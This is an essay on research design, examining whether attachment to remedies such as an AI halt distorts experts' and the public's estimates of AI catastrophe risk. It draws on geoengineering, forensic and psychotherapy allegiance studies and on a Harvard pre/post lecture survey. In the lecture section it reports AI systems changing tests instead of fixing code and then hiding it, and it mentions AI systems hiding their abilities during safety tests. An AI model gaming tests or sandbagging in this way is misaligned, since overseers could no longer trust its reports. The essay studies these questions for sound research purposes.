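Readers rated the study's validity by saying how convincing it was, whether its computer models were reliable and whether its authors were biased. They answered separate questions about the danger of climate change. One was whether there would be bad consequences "unless steps are taken", which is close to a question about r0.

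Kahan and colleagues measured polarisation by estimating how far apart typical members of two cultural groups would rate the study. "Hierarchical individualists" respect rank and prize commerce and industry, while "egalitarian communitarians" distrust commerce as a source of inequality. The researchers used two scales of cultural values and defined a typical member of each group as someone one standard deviation from the average on both.

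This gap was smaller after the geoengineering story than after the anti-pollution story. After reading about geoengineering, hierarchical individualists rated the study's validity 0.17 standard deviations higher and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower, both small changes. The drop is as much a sign of distortion as the rise, because egalitarian communitarians, who were readiest to believe in climate change, trusted the same study less when it came with a remedy they liked less.

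The geoengineering story did not reduce polarisation below the level in the control group. Much of the contrast came from the anti-pollution story, which increased polarisation above that level in the United States. The gap between the two cultural groups on climate risk itself did not differ significantly among the three conditions. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a remedy can change how people judge a study, but little evidence that it changes their estimate of the danger.

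It also tested a common worry about geoengineering, that news of a technical fix would make people complacent. People who read the geoengineering story were slightly *more* concerned about climate change (by 0.13 standard deviations) than the control group, who read a story about traffic lights. The remedy may not be the cause, because in both climate stories outside scientists took the study's findings seriously, and the traffic-light story had no such endorsement. An expert endorsement is a good reason to be more concerned. Comparing the two climate stories avoids this problem because both included the endorsement, but their pictures still differed. One had smokestacks and a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, and the other had futuristic machines.

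Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, raised a more serious objection. Kahan and colleagues wrote that they had told people about geoengineering as a possible supplement to cutting emissions. Skuce found that the story they used presented geoengineering as a certain success and a substitute for emissions cuts, which it described as "a wasteful and futile strategy". The story also said geoengineering would spare consumers and businesses the heavy costs of regulation. Skuce pointed out that the US National Academy of Sciences put the cost of capturing carbon dioxide from the air at $400 to $1,000 a tonne, well above the usual cost of cutting emissions. Reflecting sunlight is cheap but risky, and would need international regulation.

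If Skuce is right, the experiment doesn't support the researchers' advice to reduce polarisation by telling people about geoengineering. He suspects that hierarchical individualists would have liked geoengineering less had they known that it could involve new taxes and global governance. But he accepts that the false story affected people's opinions, so the experiment can still show that a remedy influences how people judge evidence.

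Skuce also noticed that the anti-pollution story called for a carbon dioxide level of 175 parts per million, which he took to be a misprint because a level that low would bring back the coldest conditions of an ice age. Anyone who recognised the figure as absurd had a good reason to distrust the scientists who proposed it, and perhaps the study they relied on. That distrust could account for some of the polarisation in the anti-pollution group, so the figure weakens the comparison that produced the main result.

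Researchers who test reactions to AI remedies could easily make the same mistakes. If they describe a halt as cheap and certain to work, or as a permanent ban on computers, they would be measuring reactions to a proposal that nobody has made.

### Reading statistics about AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, studied AI directly but used a different measure. They gave German citizens simple statistics about how well an AI system had done a job that people normally do, and tested who drew the correct conclusion. The jobs were allocating parking permits, approving self-driving cars as safe and predicting which prisoners would reoffend. If people misread the numbers more often when the correct answer conflicts with their views, those views are probably distorting how they read evidence.

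As the previous section explained, a strong prior can justify doubting a surprising study. A measure with a correct answer avoids this problem, because a strong prior can't justify misreading the study's numbers.

In two online experiments, people's general attitudes towards AI substantially distorted their reading of the evidence for all three jobs, while their preferences about regulating AI had an effect only in some cases. This fits the affect heuristic's prediction that judgements about AI follow feelings about AI more closely than feelings about a remedy. Hemesath and Tepe suspected beforehand that views on regulation might matter less, because AI regulation had not yet become a strongly partisan issue. The weak result for regulation may not apply to people who have spent years campaigning for or against a halt, since they may be much more emotionally invested in a policy than most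 of the German public.

The experiments did not assign remedies at random. Participants already had views on regulation, and those who wanted more of it may have differed from the rest in other ways. No participant estimated the probability of a catastrophe. The study shows that attitudes can distort how people read evidence about AI, but it does not show whether proposing a halt would change their r0.

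### A protocol for AI risk

The missing experiment would combine the strengths of these designs. About a week beforehand, researchers should ask participants how they feel about AI and about several possible remedies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has suitable questions about general attitudes. Its participants first rated AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and said how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. Researchers would need to add a question about each remedy, because someone who wants regulation may still hate the idea of a halt. Placing these questions among unrelated ones would make the study's purpose harder to guess.

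On the day, everyone reads the same dossier of evidence about AI risk. It should contain good arguments on both sides, since a preference has little room to operate if the evidence all points one way. A computer then assigns each person one of four texts:

- a halt to the development of more capable AI systems
- a licensing law for companies that build them
- voluntary safety standards
- an unrelated subject, as the no-remedy control

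The texts should match in length and tone, and describe each remedy as its informed supporters would, including its costs. *Controversy matters* shows how to keep the science constant. Its participants read a newspaper article by a scientist about a danger such as flu or climate change. One version contained only the scientific information, another added a call for a law to warn the public, and a third called for a law to regulate and mandate solutions. That experiment concerned the scientist's credibility, but the same design would work for r0.

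The remedy texts must also not give new information about the danger, because people often treat a precaution as a sign that a risk is real. In the first of two experiments reported in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, people who read about precautions against electromagnetic fields felt more threatened than people who read about none. In the second, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

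The researchers can tell participants that the author of their text had seen only the dossier and that the computer chose the text at random, although mentioning the random choice may lead some participants to guess what the experiment is about. The researchers should also show the texts to a separate group beforehand and ask how large a danger each one suggests. If that group thinks the halt text implies a greater danger than the licensing text, the researchers need to rewrite it.

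After reading, participants answer separate questions about r0, r1 and their support for the remedy. The r0 question must be worded identically for everyone. If the first group estimated the risk without a halt and the second estimated the risk without licensing, their answers could reasonably differ, since a world without a halt might still have licensing. It would be better to ask everyone for the probability of a specified catastrophe by a specified date if governments and companies take no safety measures beyond those already in force. To give r1, participants in the three remedy groups then estimate the same probability assuming that governments or companies adopt the remedy their group read about.

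The main prediction is an *interaction* between prior attitude and assigned remedy, meaning that how reading about a halt changes r0 should depend on whether the reader already liked halts. The researchers should register this prediction publicly before they collect any data. The table shows three invented results. In each, among people who read about no remedy, those who like halts put r0 at 10% and those who dislike halts put it at 4%.

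| What affects the answers | r0 after the halt text, people who like halts | r0 after the halt text, people who dislike halts | Sign of distortion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dossier | 10% | 4% | No |
| The halt text also seems to contain news of danger | 14.3% | 5.9% | No |
| Attachment for or against the halt | 14.3% | 2.7% | Yes |

In the second row, the odds of catastrophe rise by half in both groups, as they should if everyone treats the text as equally strong evidence. But the estimates rise by different amounts, 4.3 and 1.9 percentage points, which could look like an interaction. In the third row, the odds rise by half among people who like halts and fall by a third among people who dislike them. The researchers should commit in advance to comparing odds (or their logarithms), because comparing percentage points could make an unbiased inference look like bias.

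Including the other remedies tests both camps. Someone who opposes a halt but likes voluntary standards should give a lower r0 after reading about the halt and a higher one after reading about standards. Someone who wants a halt and thinks standards distract from it should do the opposite. If only one camp's estimates moved, that would be evidence against the claim that attachment distorts estimates on every side.

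### How many people it would take

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is conventionally small. To have an 80% chance of detecting one with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people in each group must be about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This is enough to compare the average r0 of everyone who read about a halt with that of everyone who read about no remedy.

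Testing the interaction requires more people because it compares two differences. Researchers measure the halt text's effect on people who like halts and on people who dislike them, then subtract one effect from the other. This involves four averages instead of two, which doubles the random variation, so each of the four groups needs about 784 people. If the text raises one camp's estimates by 0.1 standard deviations and lowers the other's by the same amount, the two effects differ by 0.2 standard deviations.

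The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the people invited take part, roughly the response rate Field got from AI experts.

| Comparison | People per group or cell | Total | Invitations to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt and no remedy, average effect | 392 | 784 | 7,840 |
| All four texts, average effects | 392 | 1,568 | 15,680 |
| Halt and no remedy, by prior attitude | 784 | 3,136 | 31,360 |
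| All four texts, by prior attitude | 784 | 6,272 | 62,720 |

Even the geoengineering experiment was small by this standard. It had about 3,000 participants, or about 1,000 per story. If researchers simply split each group in half by cultural values, they could reliably detect a difference between the effects on the two halves only if it was at least about 0.25 standard deviations. A smaller distortion of climate risk estimates could have gone unnoticed.

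A "small" effect could matter for AI because experts' estimates vary widely. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction between 0.25% and 12%. If the logarithms of their odds roughly follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would multiply or divide an expert's odds by about 1.8. An estimate of 3% would rise to 5.3% or fall to 1.7%. At 1.7%, the expert would reject the remedy described earlier, which is worth adopting only if the risk is above 2.5%.

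Researchers can recruit fewer people by asking everyone for an estimate of r0 in the first survey and statistically adjusting the final results for that answer. If the first and second estimates correlate at 0.8, the number needed falls by 64%, so testing whether the halt's effect depends on prior attitude would take about 1,130 people instead of 3,136. However, people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide some of the effect.

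### Why experts are hard to test

Recruiting that many AI experts would be difficult even with this reduction. Field's whole sample was 111 people. Divided into two groups, a sample of that size could reliably detect an average effect only if it were at least about 0.53 standard deviations. On the same assumption about the spread of estimates, an effect of that size would raise an expert's estimate from 3% to about 13%. Almost any plausible distortion would be smaller, so a null result would be very weak evidence against a distortion.

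Experts also come to the experiment with opinions about the remedies. Many have argued over a halt for years, and an expert in the no-remedy group may think of a halt as soon as the dossier mentions a catastrophe. The difference between the groups would then measure only the effect of being reminded of the remedy. An expert whose estimate had risen over ten years of campaigning could give the same answer whichever group they were in, and the estimate would wrongly appear undistorted. Some experts have also published their P(doom) and may be reluctant to contradict it.

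Experts are also probably more likely than the public to recognise the design. An expert who guesses that the researchers are looking for bias may take care to show none. This would be a *demand effect*, a change in answers because people sense what the questioner hopes to hear. Another expert may answer strategically, giving a high estimate in the hope that the results will help a campaign. Neither answer would reveal much about how the expert judges risk in private.

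An effect might be easier to detect if researchers asked about something experts haven't yet judged. They could give experts an unpublished study of a specific danger, such as AI systems that hide their abilities during safety tests, and assign a remedy for that danger at random. The experts would rate the study's methods and estimate how often the problem will occur in the next generation of systems. They would have no published number to defend, and events might eventually show which estimates were closest. However, the result would concern only that danger, and readers would still have to judge whether it applied to estimates of extinction risk.

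A brief search of preprints found no experiment that randomly assigned remedies to AI experts and compared their risk estimates, though a more thorough search might find one. The closest study it found was *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), which surveyed AI experts and American voters in October 2023. Participants rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, then chose whether to pause, slow, maintain or accelerate AI development. Because they all answered the same questions about remedies, the survey can't show whether the prospect of a pause changes how much danger people see.

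## Reading surveys taken before and after an advocate speaks

Surveying an audience before and after a talk takes only a lecture hall and a polling link, while an experiment with randomly assigned remedies may need thousands of participants, so readers are more likely to come across such surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an example from Harvard. Nate Soares, whose analysis puts the risk above 90%, spoke there on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. His listeners' average estimate of the risk rose by about 6 percentage points within about an hour.

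### The Harvard event

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. One was that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

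Soares advocates a halt. At the event, he proposed shutting down advanced AI research or locking down the computing power it needs, while keeping self-driving cars, medical AI and chatbots, according to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft international agreement that would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, with exceptions for some specialised systems. By 2025, about 30 models had already used more than ten times that amount. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, advises governments against taking smaller steps first.

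About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the survey before the event and 113 answered it afterwards, and the researchers could match the before and after responses of 89 people. For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

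The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The table groups the changes by how much people said they already knew about the arguments, and leaves out the one person who had heard nothing before.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
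|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Two of the paper's other figures are easy to misread. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but estimates were recorded in wide ranges, so the median could only move in large steps, and a few people crossing the 60% line can be enough to move it. The share of people who agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net change of two people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%.

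### What the design leaves open

The rise is unlikely to be chance. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. This means the results are 3,734 times as probable if people who change their answer have an 83% chance of moving up (the proportion who did) as they are if moving up and moving down are equally likely. The ratio is strong evidence that people were more likely to move up than down, but it doesn't show why. It would be the same if all 29 people who moved up had done so to please the speaker.

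The survey had no control group. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley present this design as a "bad example" because many other things can cause a change between two surveys. In a 1940 study, students read Nazi propaganda during the same weeks that France fell, and the news probably changed their attitudes more than the propaganda did. *Quasi-Experimental Research*, a textbook chapter, cites a review in which depressed patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% on average before treatment.

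Outside news is unlikely to affect answers within a single hour, but being asked the same question twice may, because some people guess the first time and think more carefully the second. This alone seems unlikely to move almost five times as many people up as down, so the event probably caused most of the rise, though its exact share can't be determined without a control group.

The audience was also unusual. The event announcement, Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk*, said that the race to build superhuman AI had put humanity "on the path to extinction" but that it was "not too late to change course". Attendees had probably read about the danger and a hint of the remedy before the first survey, and 82% of the matched group already knew at least a moderate amount about the arguments. By contrast, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same global-priority statement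 in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Self-selection alone can't explain why the same people changed their answers during the evening, but a less sympathetic audience might have changed their answers less, or in the other direction.

Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was about 4.4 points. Their estimates would have had to fall by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise.

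The ranges are too wide to measure individual changes precisely. A change from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points, while a change from 41% to 59% counts as zero. But at least one person must have moved by more than one range, because if all 35 people who changed had moved by a single range, the average rise could have been at most 5.8 points.

The differences by familiarity are less reliable. Respondents reported their familiarity only after the event, when the talk could have affected their answers. People who found the arguments surprising may have concluded that they had known little before, while those who were unmoved may have concluded that they had already known the arguments. This would make newcomers appear easier to persuade even if earlier knowledge made no difference.

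The evidence for a fall among experts is weaker still, because only two of the ten changed their answers. Kestin and Soares used a one-sided test for a rise in every other group, but for experts they reversed it and tested for a fall. Even so, the p-value was 0.25, the lowest possible with two changes, because if each were equally likely to go up or down, both would go down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares accept that this is weak evidence, but suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. The results from these ten people don't support the claim that expertise protects against an advocate's influence, or that the experts were biased against him.

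The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper, which is a reason to check their analysis, and they published enough detail for others to do so. They acknowledge most of these limitations, including possible social pressure to give a higher estimate.

The survey also leaves out most of what a reader would need to detect distortion by a remedy. Its risk question comes close to measuring r0 because it assumes little outside intervention. (The question's core wording comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. One invited researcher declined to take that survey because of its framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.) But the survey had no question about a halt or any other specific remedy. Agreement with the global-priority statement can't be used to measure support for a halt, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all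 signed the statement. The results therefore can't show whether the people who raised their estimates were the ones who liked the idea of a halt.

### Learning, pleasing the speaker and distortion

A talk can give listeners good reasons to be more worried. Soares told the audience that when people ask an AI system to fix faulty code, it sometimes changes the tests instead, apologises when they object, and then does it again while hiding it better. For anyone who hadn't heard this, it was relevant evidence about whether AI systems do what people intend. But Soares also compared AI to an oncoming train, and opened with a story about mad scientists who breed super-intelligent razor crabs. These images make the danger vivid without adding much evidence. The second survey measured the combined effect of the evidence, the images, Kestin's counterarguments and the proposed halt.

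The size of the change doesn't show whether it was reasonable. Someone who goes from 50% to 57% is treating what they heard as about 1.3 times as probable if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it isn't. For a newcomer who goes from 50% to 62%, the ratio is about 1.6. Neither is an excessive response to an hour of unfamiliar arguments, although listeners should allow for the fact that an advocate chooses which arguments to present.

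The larger shift among newcomers is also weak evidence that they learned from the speaker. They had the most to learn, but they also had the least knowledge to weigh against a vivid image, and perhaps the weakest views to stop them from giving the expected answer. Kestin and Soares see the rise in confidence as further evidence that people updated their beliefs, but a persuasive performance can also make people more confident.

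A researcher could separate the explanations by collecting more data, because they make different predictions.

| Test | If people learned from the arguments | If they gave the answer they thought the organisers wanted | If attachment to the remedy distorted their estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unconnected team asks again weeks later | Part of the change remains | Most of the change disappears | The change lasts as long as the attachment |
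| Estimates of unrelated risks | No change | No change, unless the organisers seem to want alarm in general | No change, unless the remedy would also affect those risks |
| The same arguments with another remedy or none | The same change each time | Much the same change, if the expected answer is equally obvious | The change depends on the remedy and on who likes it |

The delayed survey mainly tests for demand effects. If most of the rise remains when people no longer connect the question with Soares, they probably weren't just being polite. But a lasting change could come from learning or from distortion, since someone who leaves as a committed supporter of a halt may keep finding reasons to believe in the danger. People also forget good arguments, so a change that fades doesn't prove they were being polite.

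The organisers could also ask about an unrelated risk, such as a large asteroid impact. Soares's arguments give nobody a reason to revise that estimate, so if it also rises, the audience may have become more alarmed in general or may have thought the organisers wanted high numbers. Either could also explain part of the rise in the AI estimate. An unchanged asteroid estimate would rule out general alarm, but not distortion specific to AI.

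Only the last test separates learning from distortion by the remedy, as in the randomised experiment described earlier. It doesn't detect the influence of the razor crabs, because every version of the talk would include them. To detect that influence, the speaker would need to give another version that makes the same argument in plain language.

The same tests apply to opponents of a halt. If Dean Ball gave a talk against the ban and the audience's average estimate fell by 6 points, the cause could be good arguments about how companies handle dangerous models, politeness towards Ball, or dislike of the ban he described.

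### A better survey for a lecture organiser

An organiser could answer more of these questions by deciding at random when each person first estimates the risk. Campbell and Stanley describe a simple version in which one random half of a group answers before an event and the other half answers afterwards. They don't consider it a strong design, mainly because outside events can still affect the results, but such events matter little within a single hour. The design also prevents a person's first answer from influencing their second.

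For a lecture about a remedy, three groups would be better than two. The speaker would present the evidence about the danger first and the remedy second, without adding new evidence about the danger in the second part. The organiser could then proceed as follows:

1. At registration, ask everyone how much they know about AI risk and how they feel about several AI policies, along with questions on other subjects. Advertise the lecture without mentioning the speaker's remedy.
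2. At the door, hand out shuffled cards in three colours. One colour answers the risk question before the lecture, another between the two parts, and the third after the remedy. At each break, the other two groups answer a question about something else.
3. Ask everyone for an exact percentage instead of a range, and include an unrelated risk. Use the same wording for r0 each time. At the end, after everyone has answered that question, ask about r1 and support for the remedy.
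4. Three or four weeks later, have a different team ask all three groups again.

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the arguments and the speaker's framing of them. Comparing the last two shows what the remedy added, and the registration answers show whether that effect differed between people who already liked the remedy and people who didn't. The organiser can also ask the first group again at the end and compare their second answers with the third group's, which would show whether answering early had influenced their later answers.

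The main drawback is that one lecture's audience is too small. If estimates are spread fairly evenly from 0% to 100%, a survey of 180 people split into three groups could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more between two groups. Surveys at ten such lectures could detect a difference of about 5 points, and testing whether the remedy's effect depends on prior attitudes would take more lectures. Soares often speaks to different audiences. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* advertised another of his events for the next day. An organiser could combine results from a book tour, provided that the talk stayed much the same.

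Some listeners will already know what the speaker wants, so the organiser should use the registration answers about familiarity to check whether the result also holds among newcomers.

The follow-up survey needs a comparison group because AI news over several weeks could change everyone's estimates. The best group would be people who registered for the talk but lost a lottery for seats, since they wanted to hear the same speaker. They could attend a later talk after the follow-up. If there are enough seats for everyone, the audience of another lecture is a weaker substitute. For example, Harvard University held a geology talk in the same series the evening before Soares spoke, but its audience may differ from people who choose a talk about extinction.

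The World Bank's Development Impact blog suggests reducing demand effects by having a different organisation run the follow-up, giving a different reason for the survey, and asking people what they thought the study was about. Attendees could agree at registration to receive occasional surveys, and a private code would let researchers match their answers without recording names. Someone with no stake in the remedy should publish the planned tests, including their direction, before the first lecture, and then analyse the results.

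## Checking whether experts show the effect

The experiments on remedies tested students and members of the public, and only ten people in the matched Harvard survey rated their knowledge at expert level. The best evidence that a stake can shift an expert's judgement of risk comes from forensic psychology, where researchers have randomly assigned the stake.

Some American states can confine a sex offender in a mental hospital after his prison sentence if a court finds him too dangerous to release. Confinement is the remedy, and the experts estimate something close to r0, because they assess how dangerous the man would be without it. Each side hires its own psychologists, who often disagree even though they have usually read much the same files.

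### Forensic experts who work for one side

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, set up a fake consultation to find out why. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists from 15 states accepted free training in two instruments for assessing offenders, and 108 of them returned about three weeks later to score case files for $100 each. Before the scoring, a retired lawyer gave them a 15-minute talk. He told some, chosen at random, that he worked for the prosecution and the others that he worked for the defence.

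RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013) reports some of what participants heard from the man who posed as a lawyer for each side. As a defender, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. As a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. In both roles he hinted that more work would follow. Both sides used the same files, which came from real cases. Only four participants guessed that the job was fake, and the researchers discarded their scores.

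The experts used two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has a maximum score of 40 and requires the expert to judge traits such as glibness and superficial charm. The Static-99R has a maximum score of 12 and is based mostly on recorded facts, such as the offender's age and past convictions. On the PCL-R, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the main cases about 3 points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence.

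*An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the effect sizes in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts them into the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert scores an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert does. This conversion assumes that scores on each side follow a bell curve of the same width. Without bias, the chance would be 50%.

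| Instrument | Effect size | Chance that the prosecution expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R (more judgement) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R (more recorded fact) | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |

The differences on the Static-99R were statistically significant in at most one of the four cases, probably because its rules leave experts less to decide. Two experts who read the same interview notes can more easily disagree about whether a man is glib than about his age. This fits Kunda's account, in which people reason their way to the conclusion they want only when they can make a respectable case for it. Short describes a similar result from another experiment, in which McAuliff and Arter (2016) asked 25 experts to assess a police interview with a child. The experts leaned towards the side that had hired them, especially when the interview had no blatant flaws.

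The most quoted result from Murrie's experiment exaggerates the effect. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than 6 points higher in 29% of pairs. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. But that would be true only if experts applied the checklist as consistently as its published error rate implies, and these experts didn't. In one case, scores from the prosecution side alone ranged from about 12 to 35. An average gap of 3 points and the effect sizes above imply a standard deviation of around 4 points on each side, so the prosecution expert would score more than 6 points higher in about 15% of pairs even if nobody were biased. The allegiance effect therefore roughly doubled the number of large gaps.

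Because the scores were so scattered, nobody could have worked out an expert's side from a single score either. In the case just mentioned, the defence scores ran from about 17 to 34, entirely inside the prosecution's range. The researchers found no traits that identified the susceptible experts: experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders made no difference. The experts couldn't tell who was susceptible either. In follow-up surveys described in the project report on Grantome, they all agreed that allegiance was a problem in the field, but most thought themselves fairly free of it. Clinicians in public service thought private practitioners were more vulnerable, and older clinicians thought younger ones were.

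The experiment doesn't show what produced the allegiance, because the lawyer offered money, the prospect of more money, a sense of being on a team, and a partisan view of sex offenders all at once. The partisan view is a form of framing, and an expert might reasonably have treated the lawyer's remark that the cases were a select group as information. That explanation fits less well with the instructions for a scoring instrument, which are to rate the man in the file rather than offenders in general.

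The effect also doesn't appear every time. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people with training in assessing witnesses to judge an allegation of child abuse. Each was told, at random, that the defence, the prosecution's side or the court had hired them. Most were still students, and only ten were certified specialists. Their ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but those assigned to the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those assigned to the prosecution's side. Using a structured method for comparing hypotheses did not significantly change this. An AI expert could similarly give a defensible number while leaving out most of the evidence against it, and a reader who checked only the number would miss the omission.

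### Experts who choose their side

Allegiance looks larger in real trials than in the experiment. According to Short, Murrie's team compared PCL-R scores from 23 real trials in Texas and found a gap of 1.03 standard deviations between the two sides. Real experts spend weeks with the lawyers who hire them, which may strengthen the effect. Lawyers can also look for sympathetic experts, and experts can turn down work they dislike.

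Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, measured that last kind of selection. She asked 206 American forensic psychologists how strongly they supported the death penalty and whose requests they would accept in a capital case. On a scale from 1 to 9, support averaged 3.33 among the 140 who would work for anyone, 2.04 among the 18 who would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and 2.69 among the 42 who would refuse all such work. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Psychologists who opposed the death penalty more strongly were more likely to work only for the defence or to refuse capital cases. But most of the 206 would work for anyone, and even they leaned against the death penalty on average.

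People choose jobs in AI in much the same way, and this alone can create a large gap in risk estimates. Suppose 1,000 people finish doctorates in machine learning. A hundred of them put r0 at 20%, and the other 900 put it at 2%. Half of the worried group go to work on AI safety, but only 2% of the rest do. The safety field then has 68 members, whose average estimate is about 15%, while everyone else averages about 3%. The averages differ fivefold even though nobody has changed an estimate since graduating. Selection can also lower the average in an AI company, because people who think the work is too dangerous don't apply or don't stay.

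Each person may still be reading the evidence honestly, but the average opinion within either group is a poor guide to what a neutral person would conclude.

### Researchers who test their own therapies

Researchers can also become attached to a treatment they invented. Psychotherapy trials are useful for checking this because they measure whether patients recover, and several teams have usually tested the same therapy.

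In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) examined 30 meta-analyses covering 240 trials. They classed a trial as allied if one of its authors had developed the therapy, or had trained or supervised the therapists. Within each meta-analysis, they compared allied trials with the others. The therapy's odds ratio (the odds of a good outcome with the therapy, divided by the odds without it) was on average 1.31 times as large in allied trials (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). If a therapy doubled the odds of recovery in the other trials, it would typically multiply them by about 2.6 in allied trials.

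The results varied a good deal around the average. Allied trials did better in 18 of the meta-analyses and worse in 12. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which most of the trials tested, the ratio was only 1.07 and could easily have been due to chance. It was 2.39 when the same person had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, though the interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.99.

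Researchers disagree about what this correlation means. Some say allegiance biases the trials, for instance because enthusiasts design weak comparisons or leave disappointing results unpublished. Others say the correlation reflects real differences between treatments. The inventor of a therapy may deliver it better, and a psychologist who has seen one therapy succeed for ten years has a good reason to prefer it. In that case the results came before the allegiance, just as an AI researcher's worry may come before a career in safety.

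Dragioti and colleagues' figures don't settle whether skilled delivery explains the effect. If it did, supervising the therapists should help even when the supervisor hadn't invented the therapy. Studies with weaker forms of allegiance, such as supervision or training alone, showed no such benefit, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. The ratio was 1.54 in trials that didn't check whether therapists had delivered the treatment as planned, and 0.99 in trials that did. We would expect this difference if checks prevent bias, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that it could be due to chance. The direction of the effect also remains in doubt because, although every trial randomized its patients, researchers weren't randomly assigned a therapy to favour.

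A trial's result can depend as much on the comparison as on the treatment. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a meta-analysis of humanistic therapy, found that many trials compared it with a therapy the researchers favoured, and that many used a version of humanistic therapy that wasn't a genuine treatment. It cites an earlier finding that supportive therapy for depression is as effective as other therapies once researchers' allegiance is taken into account. One safeguard is to have supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial. A later section describes an adversarial collaboration that applies a similar idea to forecasts of AI risk.

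### What carries over to AI forecasts

Murrie could detect bias without knowing which offenders would offend again. Both groups of experts scored the same files, so any difference between their averages beyond chance had to come from the side they thought they were on. This is encouraging for research on AI risk, where the right answer is seldom known. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction by comparing it with what happened, but researchers could still detect bias in such forecasts if they could assign experts a stake at random.

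The psychotherapy approach transfers less well to AI risk because it needs neutral studies for comparison. Even in psychotherapy, Dragioti and colleagues had to leave out nine meta-analyses because every trial in them had an allied author. Estimates of AI risk mostly come from people who work on AI safety, build AI systems or campaign about them, and it is hard to say who would count as neutral.

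The result for the two instruments probably does apply to estimates of AI risk. A P(doom) has no scoring manual, so a preference should be able to influence it at least as much as it can a PCL-R score. Neither seniority nor sincerity protected the forensic experts from bias, which is also a reason to give little weight to an AI expert's assurance of being unbiased, whichever remedy that expert supports.

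The size of the effect in forensic experts can't be applied directly to AI experts. If AI experts' estimates vary as widely as they did in the forecasting tournament, a gap of 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations would separate an expert at 3% from one at about 14% to 28%. That range is so wide mainly because AI experts already disagree so much, and there is no evidence that attachment shifts their estimates by the same fraction of that disagreement. Their stakes also differ, since a forensic expert in the experiment had known the lawyer for 15 minutes and had no public position to defend. An AI expert may have spent a decade on one side of the debate, which gives attachment more time to affect their judgment, but they have also spent that decade answering critics.

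### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

Field sent his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of those who gave their profession, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. The published percentages are consistent with 86 people answering that question, so probably only eight of them worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported Field's work.

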